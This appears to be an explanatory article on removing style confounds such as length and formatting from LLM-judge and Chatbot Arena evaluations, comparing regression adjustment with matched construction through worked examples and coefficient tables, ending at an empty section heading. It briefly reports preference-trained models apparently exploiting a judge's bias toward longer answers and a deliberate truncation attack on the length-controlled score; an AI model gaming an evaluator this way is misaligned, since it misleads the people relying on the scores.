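# Removing style confounds from judge evaluation: regression adjustment and matched construction compared

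## What a style confound is and the two ways to remove it

Developers compare language models by giving two of them the same question and asking a judge which answer is better. The judge can be a person, but is now routinely another AI model because that costs less. Both kinds of judge respond to an answer's content and its style, meaning features of presentation such as length, headers, lists, bold text and tone. A style confound arises when two models differ in both style and content, so one cannot tell from the verdicts alone which difference led to the judge's preference.

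Suppose someone asks how many days February had in 1900. One model answers "28, because a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." Another writes 300 words under three headers, recounts the Julian and Gregorian calendar reforms, and concludes in bold that the month had 29 days because 4 divides 1900. A judge that picks the long answer may have missed the error, caught it but given more weight to the history, or favored the layout. Test makers build pairs like this on purpose. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes cases in which the correct answer is just the line "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a long chain of reasoning from a strong model.

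The same difficulty affects comparisons between whole models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group behind the site, gives the hypothetical example of a model A that is accurate but terse and a model B that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted answers. Votes between A and B mix accuracy and style into one score.

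### Verdicts, win rates and log-odds

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. To guard against this, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives each judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counts a win only when both verdicts name the same model. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions, compares every model with one fixed baseline model, and its judge returns a probability instead of a plain choice. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate on this benchmark as the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's.

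This invented example shows how style can affect a win rate and how regression is meant to remove that effect. A judge compares models A and B on 200 questions. A gives the longer answer on 160 of them and wins 120 of those (75%). It gives the shorter answer on the other 40 and wins 8 (20%). Overall, A wins 128 of the 200 questions (64%) and looks clearly better than B.

Percentages are a poor scale for separating the effects of model and length because they stop at 0 and 100. An effect that raises a win rate from 50% to 75% cannot raise a 90% win rate by the same 25 points. Statisticians therefore convert a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes +1.10 and 20% becomes −1.39. Logistic regression treats the log-odds of a win as a sum of contributions, and two are enough here. The first, m, is for being model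 A instead of B. The second, s, is for length, and is added when A's answer is longer and subtracted when it is shorter.

m + s = 1.10 (A longer)

m − s = −1.39 (A shorter)

The solution is m = −0.14 and s = 1.24. With the length term at zero, A's log-odds of winning are −0.14, which is a win rate of 46%. By this estimate, A is slightly worse than B, and its 64% to 36% lead came from writing longer answers. None of the 200 comparisons had answers of equal length, so the 46% is calculated on the assumption that being longer helps A exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

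### Ranking models and testing judges

The phrase "judge evaluation" covers two tasks. In the first, people use a judge's verdicts to rank models, and nobody knows the right verdict for any given pair of answers. In the second, people test the judge itself by measuring its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is already labeled. *RankJudge* (2026), for instance, generates pairs of conversations in which one is unambiguously worse and compares 21 judges on them. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both AI judges and reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score that represents human preference. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as its choice.

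*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compared judges' results on single pairs with the rankings they produced, and found that doing well at one task does not guarantee doing well at the other. Han and Kim measured both on the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one human vote. All five of their judges had low agreement with that vote, with Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the five, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the nine models almost as the human voters did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. The judge with the lowest kappa had a tau of only 0.17.

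A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still rank models well, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. Errors caused by a steady preference don't cancel out. If a model writes long answers to nearly everything, a judge that prefers long answers will repeatedly err in that model's favour, and collecting more verdicts will only make the wrong result look more certain. Han and Kim's figures are consistent with this but don't isolate style as the cause. On the 23 pairs of models where human voters had a clear favourite, three of the five judges failed to settle on that favourite in 26% to 70% of cases, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

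Regression adjustment estimates the effect of style from verdicts already collected and subtracts it. It developed mainly in model ranking, where verdicts are plentiful and labels are missing. Matched construction controls style in the pairs themselves, and developed mainly in judge testing, where the test maker decides what the judge will see. Their results are not interchangeable, because the first compares models and the second measures a judge. The adjusted 46% in the example compares model A with model B according to one judge, but it doesn't show whether that judge was right about any of the 200 questions. A judge that is 90% accurate on pairs of equal length may still favour a wordy model when lengths differ.

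### Three questions that look alike

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, and an estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data; *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives nearly the same definitions. A leaderboard score can be a good estimate of a different quantity from the one its readers assume. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) lists the estimand among the things a reader needs to interpret a published ranking. "Removing length" can refer to at least three estimands.

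Dubois and colleagues ask which answer would win if both were equally long. The result is still a judge's preference, subject to the judge's blind spots and any bias toward headers. The question is also hypothetical, because a 300-word account of the calendar cut to one sentence is a different answer, and the cut might remove the error or leave only the error. They list among their limitations the assumption that one would want to compare models at equal length.

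A calendar is enough to determine which model has the better content when the question is about February 1900. Open-ended requests require an expert, a reference answer or a check of the facts, and subtracting length from a judge's verdicts provides none of these. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by human preference, in effect treating the two as separate measurements.

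The effect of length alone on a judge can be measured without comparing models, by lengthening an answer without changing what it says and checking whether the verdict changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define this effect for reward models as the average change in score when one attribute of an answer changes and everything else stays fixed. They also point out that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Padding short answers and trimming long ones may therefore give different estimates for the same judge.

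Tests with labelled pairs often use a simpler measure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second has a length bias of 25 percentage points. Some of that gap could arise because pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder to judge.

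A large value for one of the three quantities doesn't imply a large value for the others. For example, a judge's strong preference for length doesn't distort a ranking of models that all write equally long answers. But when answer lengths differ, even a weak preference can reverse the order of two models that are close in quality.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Suppose that model A in the example writes at length when it knows the subject and briefly when it is guessing. Its knowledge then produces both the long answers and the wins, so length and winning would correlate even if the judge ignored length. Some or all of the 1.24 that the regression attributed to length would then be due to knowledge. Reber and colleagues describe the same problem with tone. If the negative texts in a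 collection also contain more typos, comparing average scores will show an effect of negativity even for a reward model that reacts only to typos.

A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect. If training has made model A wordy and the judge favors wordy answers, then length is one of the ways A wins. Subtracting the effect of length leaves what Dubois and colleagues call the direct effect of the model. Whether to subtract it is a choice about what should count, which can't be settled from the data.

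Length has been called both a mediator and a confounder. Dubois and colleagues draw it as a mediator in their causal diagram, although their abstract refers to "confounders". LMSYS calls it a confounder and concedes that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), on reward model training, draws length as a potential confounder that may share a cause with the answer itself. Much of the disagreement disappears once the effect being estimated is specified. Length is a mediator for the effect of a *model* on the verdict, because it lies on the path between them. For the effect of *content* on the verdict, the model is a common cause of content and length, so an answer's length gets mixed up with its merit.

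### When a preference for length is a bias

Sometimes the extra words are padding. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared models' answers to legal questions with expert references that averaged 536 words, but the wordiest model averaged about 2,320. The extra text was largely structure and exposition, such as explanations of undisputed elements of a rule. A judge that rewards such material for adding length is making a mistake on almost any view of quality.

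How often judges favour longer answers depends heavily on how this is measured. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed, harmless padding string to answers, the bias score was 0.547 for a small judge and roughly 0.13 for the strongest ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges on another set of questions, but warned against generalising from its single rubric and single measure of length difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and treated a tie as the correct verdict. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a length correction fitted to one of these two judges would have the wrong sign for the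 other.

In other cases, longer answers contain more information. Soumik also cut answers off mechanically, so that the longer version was more complete, and all five judges chose the longer version between 88% and 100% of the time. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which tends to increase with length. GPT-4's detailed answers beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. Repeating the same answer three times added words but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. This is evidence against the idea that judges reward length alone, but such repetition is an obvious fault, so the result is weak evidence about how judges treat padding that reads smoothly.

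Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, shows how easily the two cases get confused. Six judges graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. This does not seem to reflect a simple preference for length, because one family of models wrote 2.3 times as much as the other and earned almost the same marks, 0.875 of the maximum against 0.868. Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of the required points is both longer and better, so length tracks completeness within a question but not across writing styles. These judges had a marking scheme, which a judge that only picks the better of two answers usually lacks, so such a judge may behave differently.

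Readers may also want longer or better-formatted answers. In the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), human judges leaned towards longer responses by 12.9% and AI judges by 17.3%. If the aim is to predict what people will prefer, only the excess over the human figure is an error. Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (the markup behind headers, lists and bold text). Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The first version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length because its developers had found similar leanings in humans. Dubois and colleagues report that the developers changed their minds after it came into use as a public leaderboard, since model builders could exploit the judge's preference more than human readers would probably have allowed.

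Whether a feature of an answer counts as style depends on the criterion being judged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit as preserving what is being measured if the correct verdict under that criterion stays the same. For example, making a text's tone more formal should not change a judge's verdict when the criterion is whether the claims fit the evidence, but it should when the criterion is tone.

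### The two remedies

Regression adjustment leaves the answers as the models wrote them. The analyst collects verdicts, records how much the answers in each pair differ in length, headers, lists and other style features, and fits a logistic regression with terms for the models and the style differences. Setting the style differences to zero gives the adjusted result, as in the change from 64% to 46% above. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and Chatbot Arena's style control both use this method, with different formulas. It needs no new answers or verdicts, so anyone with the records can apply it to old data. However, it can remove only the effects of features that someone thought to count, and its estimate of how much style contributed to a win depends on the variation in the data.

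Matched construction controls style before the judge sees the answers. Researchers can select pairs of existing answers that are alike in length or format, or have a person or model rewrite an answer so that the new version ideally differs only in the feature under study. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair. Researchers can hold style equal so that it cannot explain the verdict, or vary it deliberately and measure its effect by how the verdict changes. The difficulty is in making the pairs, because selection discards every answer without a close match, and a model that rewrites a text to change its tone will often correct the typos too.

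## How regression adjustment works in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and Chatbot Arena's style control both date from 2024. AlpacaEval's method came first and adjusted only for length. LMSYS cited it as a precedent and extended the idea to four style features. The two methods differ in who judges the responses, how many opponents each model faces, and whether length counts equally for every model.

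### The AlpacaEval formula

AlpacaEval's baseline in 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model too. For each of the 805 instructions, Dubois and colleagues write the evaluated model's log-odds of winning as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the difference in general strength between the evaluated model m and the baseline b.

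The second term captures the effect of length. In it, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and +1. A gap of 0.5 standard deviations becomes 0.46, a gap of 1 becomes 0.76, a gap of 2 becomes 0.96 and a gap of 3 becomes just over 0.99. An answer much longer than the baseline's therefore gains almost nothing from extra length, which is how Dubois and colleagues expected length to work. The slope φ_m sets how strongly length affects the verdict for model m.

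In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how closely the evaluated model's results follow it. If GPT-4 Turbo is weak at coding, for example, most challengers will do better on the coding instructions. The term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between instructions. It doesn't remove bias, because the evaluated model doesn't cause an instruction's difficulty.

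In an invented example, a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ_m = 0.8, and the third term is zero for the instruction. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which is a 55% chance of winning. At equal length, only the −0.4 remains, and the chance is 40%.

### Fitting the formula and removing length

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties, γ_x, by fitting one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one. They then use the resulting 805 values to estimate θ, φ and ψ separately for each model from the verdicts on that model.

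Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the public leaderboard leaves every published score unchanged. Refitting the instruction difficulties each time would improve them slightly, but Dubois and colleagues didn't think that was worth constantly revising the scores. With 128 models, there are 103,040 verdicts, which is plenty to estimate the formula's 1,189 unknowns (three per model and one per instruction). For smaller leaderboards, they also add regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps a regression from fitting a few cases too closely.

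The last step is to set the length term to zero:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. Averaging comes after this conversion because the function is curved, so the average of the 805 probabilities differs from the probability at the average log-odds. The result is a prediction of what the judge would have preferred.

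This calculation aims to estimate what statisticians call a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing one thing while holding a mediator at a chosen value. Here the model that writes the answer changes, and the mediator, the length difference, is held at zero. Zero is a natural choice, but someone who cared about long reports could hold every answer at one standard deviation above the baseline's length and would be estimating a different controlled direct effect. The regression recovers either effect only if it has the right functional form and includes every common cause of length and winning, and these conditions often fail.

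Dubois and colleagues wanted to keep two properties of a raw win rate. Identity means that a model compared with itself scores 50%. Symmetry means that if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time. Both properties hold because every term is built as a difference. When a model is compared with itself, the two strengths cancel, the length gap is zero and the instruction term disappears, so the log-odds are zero and the win rate is 50%. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, and logistic(−v) = 1 − logistic(v), so the two win rates sum to 100%. Any other term built this way, such as one for headers or lists, would preserve both properties.

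Cruder corrections can produce win rates that don't add up to 100%. In the previous section's invented example, model A won 64% of comparisons and B won 36%. Dividing A's rate by 1.25 because it writes more and B's by 0.8 because it writes less gives 51% and 45%, which add up to only 96%. Keeping the log-odds structure avoids this problem. It also lets us predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard from their separate comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so we can change the baseline without any new judging.

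### How the length-controlled score did in tests

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. They ran each model with its normal prompt, with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and with an instruction to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent for five of the models.

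| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Verbose: raw | Verbose: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

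In the raw scores, adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64%. Claude 2.1, when verbose, overtook a Mixtral model that it had trailed. Adjustment narrowed the range of the baseline model's scores from 41 points to 10 and, across models, reduced the standard deviation relative to the average score from 25% to 10%.

Adjustment helped some models more than others. Mixtral's range nearly disappeared, but the June 2023 GPT-4's only fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. This is partly because adjustment raised these models' scores to a level where the same change in log-odds covers more percentage points. On the log-odds scale, GPT-4's range fell from 1.07 to 0.62. Some of the remaining range may also reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to be brief can leave out things a reader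 needs.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 GPT-4, with answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, had a raw win rate of 15.8%. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, had 34.9%. After adjustment, their scores were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.0%, and GPT-4 climbed 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

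After regression adjustment, the Spearman rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the 38 models that appeared on both. The gain could still be partly luck, since a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07.

The Arena ranking used for comparison was not adjusted for style, because LMSYS introduced style control only later, so it reflected any preference voters had for long and well-formatted answers. The 0.98 correlation is evidence that length-controlled AlpacaEval ranks models in nearly the same order as human voters do, but not that its score isolates the quality of the content. If voters slightly prefer longer answers and the GPT-4 judge strongly prefers them, removing the judge's preference completely would bring the two rankings closer together, even though it removes more than the judge's excess over the voters. Dubois and colleagues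 call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may attend more to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy.

### Two simpler corrections

AlpacaEval users had proposed other ways to deal with length, and Dubois and colleagues compared two of them with the regression. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the two groups' win rates. In the invented example, A won 75% of the comparisons where it wrote more and 20% of those where it wrote less, so its length-balanced win rate is 47.5%, close to the regression's 46%. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the one that worked best.

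| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across the three prompts | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column comes from a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were strong and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. Weakly regularising φ_m, which makes the fit attribute losses to the model first and length second, lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

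Balancing did much worse under the same attack because it weights each group equally, regardless of size. In the invented example, the 40 comparisons where A wrote less count as much as the 160 where it wrote more. A developer can therefore leave only a few good answers in one group and have them determine half the score. Normalising was more robust to truncation than the regression and came fairly close on the other measures. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity and its results still have the properties of win rates. Hu and colleagues later avoided the length term with AdapAlpaca, which gives the judge baseline answers of similar length.

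### Bradley-Terry ratings and style control

Chatbot Arena can't use a win rate against one baseline, because its models meet many different opponents. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, visitors write their own questions and learn the models' names only after voting. To turn these votes into a ranking, LMSYS uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model m a single strength β_m and assumes that

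log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C two times out of three, they are 2 to 1. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so the formula predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if A and C never meet. With hundreds of models and uneven numbers of votes, the predictions never fit perfectly, so a logistic regression finds the strengths that fit best. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. The published scores are these strengths, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

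Style control adds one term for each feature of style:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The four z's describe how A's answer differs from B's in length (in tokens, the word fragments that models process) and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the c's, which are the weights of those differences, together with the strengths. LMSYS explains that length gets its own Arena score, just like a model. The adjusted ranking uses only the β's.

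Each z starts from the relative difference (A − B)/(A + B), so the same gap gives a larger value when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's tanh depends only on the absolute gap, so it gives the same value for both pairs.

The fit produced these coefficients in 2024:

| Feature | All four controlled | Formatting only | Length only |
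|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Long answers usually contain more formatting. If the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists includes some of length's effect and is more than three times as large as when length is included. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting effects were second-order.

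The meaning of the 0.249 coefficient depends on the units of z, but LMSYS's formula has only the word "normalize" in front of the fraction. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which follows Arena's implementation, explains that the relative difference is standardised, which means dividing it by its standard deviation across all battles. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes LMSYS's features in the same way. So 0.249 is the change in log-odds when A's relative length advantage grows by one standard deviation. Between two models of equal strength with equal formatting, that raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and two standard deviations raise it to 62%. An advantage of one standard deviation in lists adds less than one percentage point.

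If the length difference weren't standardised, a coefficient of 0.249 would describe a much weaker effect. The relative difference reaches 1 only when the other answer is empty. An answer twice as long as its rival has a relative difference of 0.33 and would have a 52% chance of winning. LMSYS doesn't give the standard deviation, so the 0.249 can't be converted into an effect per hundred words.

A 56% chance of winning corresponds to about 43 points on the Arena scale, and leading models are often closer together than that. Before the adjustment, five of the top models shared sixth place, because Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate. After it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4th, Llama 3.1 405B was still 6th, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash was 9th, GPT-4o-mini was 11th and Grok-2-mini was 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall, and from 14th to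 7th on a subset of harder prompts.

Controlling for length alone would have raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone would have raised it to 8th, even though length has a much larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on the coefficient multiplied by how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus probably wrote answers of fairly normal length but with much less formatting than its rivals.

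### The same regression on other votes

Other groups have used the method and found different coefficients. Zilinskas and colleagues applied it to about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When the regression included only formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% for headers and 7% for lists. After they added length and several measures of vocabulary and readability, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, and the figure for length was 8%.

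On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in bold text with only 2% higher odds. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable because LMSYS standardises the relative difference between two answers, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference. Their regression also includes vocabulary measures that overlap with length and absorb part of its effect. They tested whether formatting features reinforce each other, for example whether bold matters more in an answer with headers, and found no combination that stood out. This supports adding the terms without interactions, at least for formatting.

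Adjusting the French ratings for formatting moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th, even though the raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. A correlation across 116 models can be high even when the order near the top changes, because scores there are close. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two rankings side by side.

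Coefficients vary more when they are estimated from small samples. Huang and colleagues had people compare models that ten AI agents had trained, and estimated coefficients for the same four features in each of two rounds of votes. In the first round, with 795 votes, the length coefficient was 0.169, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.370, and the bold coefficient was 0.223. In the second, with 1,096 votes on retrained versions of the models, the length coefficient was 0.394 and the bold coefficient was close to zero. Chance may account for much of the change, but the retrained models also wrote differently, so voters were choosing between different kinds of answers. The adjustment still mattered for the first round's main result, reducing the best agent-trained model's gap behind NVIDIA's own version from 21 rating points to one.

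*VisionArena* (2024) used the same terms for conversations about images and found that style especially affected captioning. Its explanation is that when both models describe a picture reasonably well, users may have little besides style to choose by. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time isn't a feature of the answer, but voters may still penalize a model for it, and the regression can treat it like any other difference between the two sides.

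### Tone, and the settings in use in 2026

In April 2025 the company that had taken over Chatbot Arena from LMSYS, then called LMArena, tried adding tone to the regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive, by the chatbot's wording alone. The regression then included these classes and an emoji count along with the original four features. Unlike the earlier features, which are counts, the tone classes are assigned by another model, so its mistakes carry over into the adjustment.

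The coefficients for tone were small, at +0.029 for very positive, +0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The coefficient for length in the same regression was 0.238, and emojis had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Tone appears to matter more in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures also reflect other differences between the answers, including their length and which models wrote them. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask the chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back. Tone is part of what those users asked for, so it would be a mistake to treat it as only a matter of style.

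LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry for it, and when Huang and colleagues followed Arena's method in October 2026, they used the original four features. It seems that tone never became part of the standard adjustment.

According to Huang and colleagues, Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, so a reader who quotes an Arena score without checking is probably quoting an adjusted one. Arena releases the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, however, it set the search leaderboard to show ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

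In May 2026 Arena added two non-style terms to the regression for those four leaderboards. They adjust for two biases that appeared in the votes after Arena began turning some one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the chat came from a model by the same company.

### Where the two designs differ

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length slope for each model, while Chatbot Arena estimates one slope for all. Separate slopes can account for the fact that extra length may help a model whose long answers are full of useful detail more than one that pads. But each slope is estimated from only 805 verdicts, all on answers that the model's own developer controls. This is why developers could game the adjustment by truncating answers, and why the slope needed regularisation. Arena's slope pools the votes on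 every model, so one developer can do little to shift it. But Arena makes the same deduction for a given length advantage whether the extra words were detail or padding.

The choice of slopes also affects what an adjusted ranking means. With a common slope, changing the length difference at which models are compared adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, so the ranking stays the same. With separate slopes, the ranking can change. Suppose model X has a strength of 0 and a length slope of 0.2, and model Y has a strength of −0.1 and a length slope of 0.8. X is ahead when both models' answers are as long as the baseline's. When their answers are one standard deviation longer, Y is ahead, with log-odds of −0.1 + 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.51 against X's 0.2 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.15. Because AlpacaEval fits separate slopes, its length-controlled ranking is strictly a ranking at equal length.

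AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, while Chatbot Arena uses human votes. An AI judge's excess preference for length is a measurement error, and the regression has to be refitted for each new judge. When Dubois and colleagues reran a small comparison with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, the win rates changed, in one case from 33% to 46%, but the five models stayed in the same order. On Arena, the length coefficient describes the voters' own preferences, so subtracting it estimates what they would choose if style were equal rather than correcting a measurement error.

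*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark, combines the two designs by applying Arena's regression to an AI judge's verdicts. It replaces the counts of headers, lists and bold passages with their density, so that a long answer doesn't count as heavily formatted just because it is long. Length was again the most influential feature.

AlpacaEval's single baseline also means that "equal length" is the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo was wordy by the standards of early 2024, with answers nearly 50% longer than Claude 3 Opus's, so the adjusted score for Opus is a prediction about answers much longer than it usually wrote. Arena has no such reference length. A battle between two terse models and a battle between two wordy ones both count as equal in length, and both provide direct evidence of how people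 vote when length doesn't differ. However, each new batch of votes can change Arena's style coefficients, and therefore the scores of unchanged models, whereas a published AlpacaEval score stays fixed.

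## When regression adjustment gives the wrong answer

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena use regression to estimate the effect of style on win rates, then subtract it. The estimates are based on how often answers won when they happened to be long or heavily formatted. Nobody assigned these features at random, so something else could have made those answers win. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced style control, calling its analysis "still observational". Its example was a reasoning question, where working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting later.

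### Two worlds with the same verdicts

Suppose a model competes with a baseline on a large set of prompts. On half of them, its answers are as long as the baseline's and it wins 55.0% of the time (log-odds 0.2). On the other half, its answers are one unit longer and it wins 73.1% of the time (log-odds 1.0). Its raw win rate is 64.0%. A logistic regression fits these figures exactly with a strength of 0.2 and a length slope of 0.8, so the adjusted win rate is 55.0%.

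In world A, the judge is unbiased. The model's answers are longer on half the prompts because they contain more content, and the judge rewards that content. The 64.0% is a fair measure of how often the model's answers are better. In world B, the longer answers contain nothing extra and the judge rewards padding. On every prompt, the model should win only 55.0% of the time based on content alone.

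Every verdict, length and coefficient is the same in both worlds, so more verdicts of the same kind can't distinguish them. An evaluator can tell them apart by taking the answers from the equal-length half, adding words but no information, and showing them to the judge again. The win rate stays at 55.0% in world A and rises to 73.1% in world B.

Even in world A, 55.0% may be the right answer to the question Dubois and colleagues ask. If the two halves of the prompts are otherwise alike, a model held to the baseline's length would lose its extra content and win 55.0% of comparisons in both halves. But as a measure of the quality of the model's content, 55.0% is nine points too low.

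For most judges, part of the 0.8 probably comes from better content and part from bias. The table shows what the model's content would deserve under different splits.

| Slope due to the judge's bias | Slope due to better content | Win rate on content alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 64.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.8% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 55.0% |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 50.0% |

As long as neither part is negative, the win rate that a reader interested in content would want lies between the raw and adjusted rates, which is a good reason to publish both. In the last row it falls outside that range, because the model's longer answers are worse than its shorter ones, the judge's preference for longer answers hides this, and the adjustment subtracts too little.

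### Evidence about which world a judge is in

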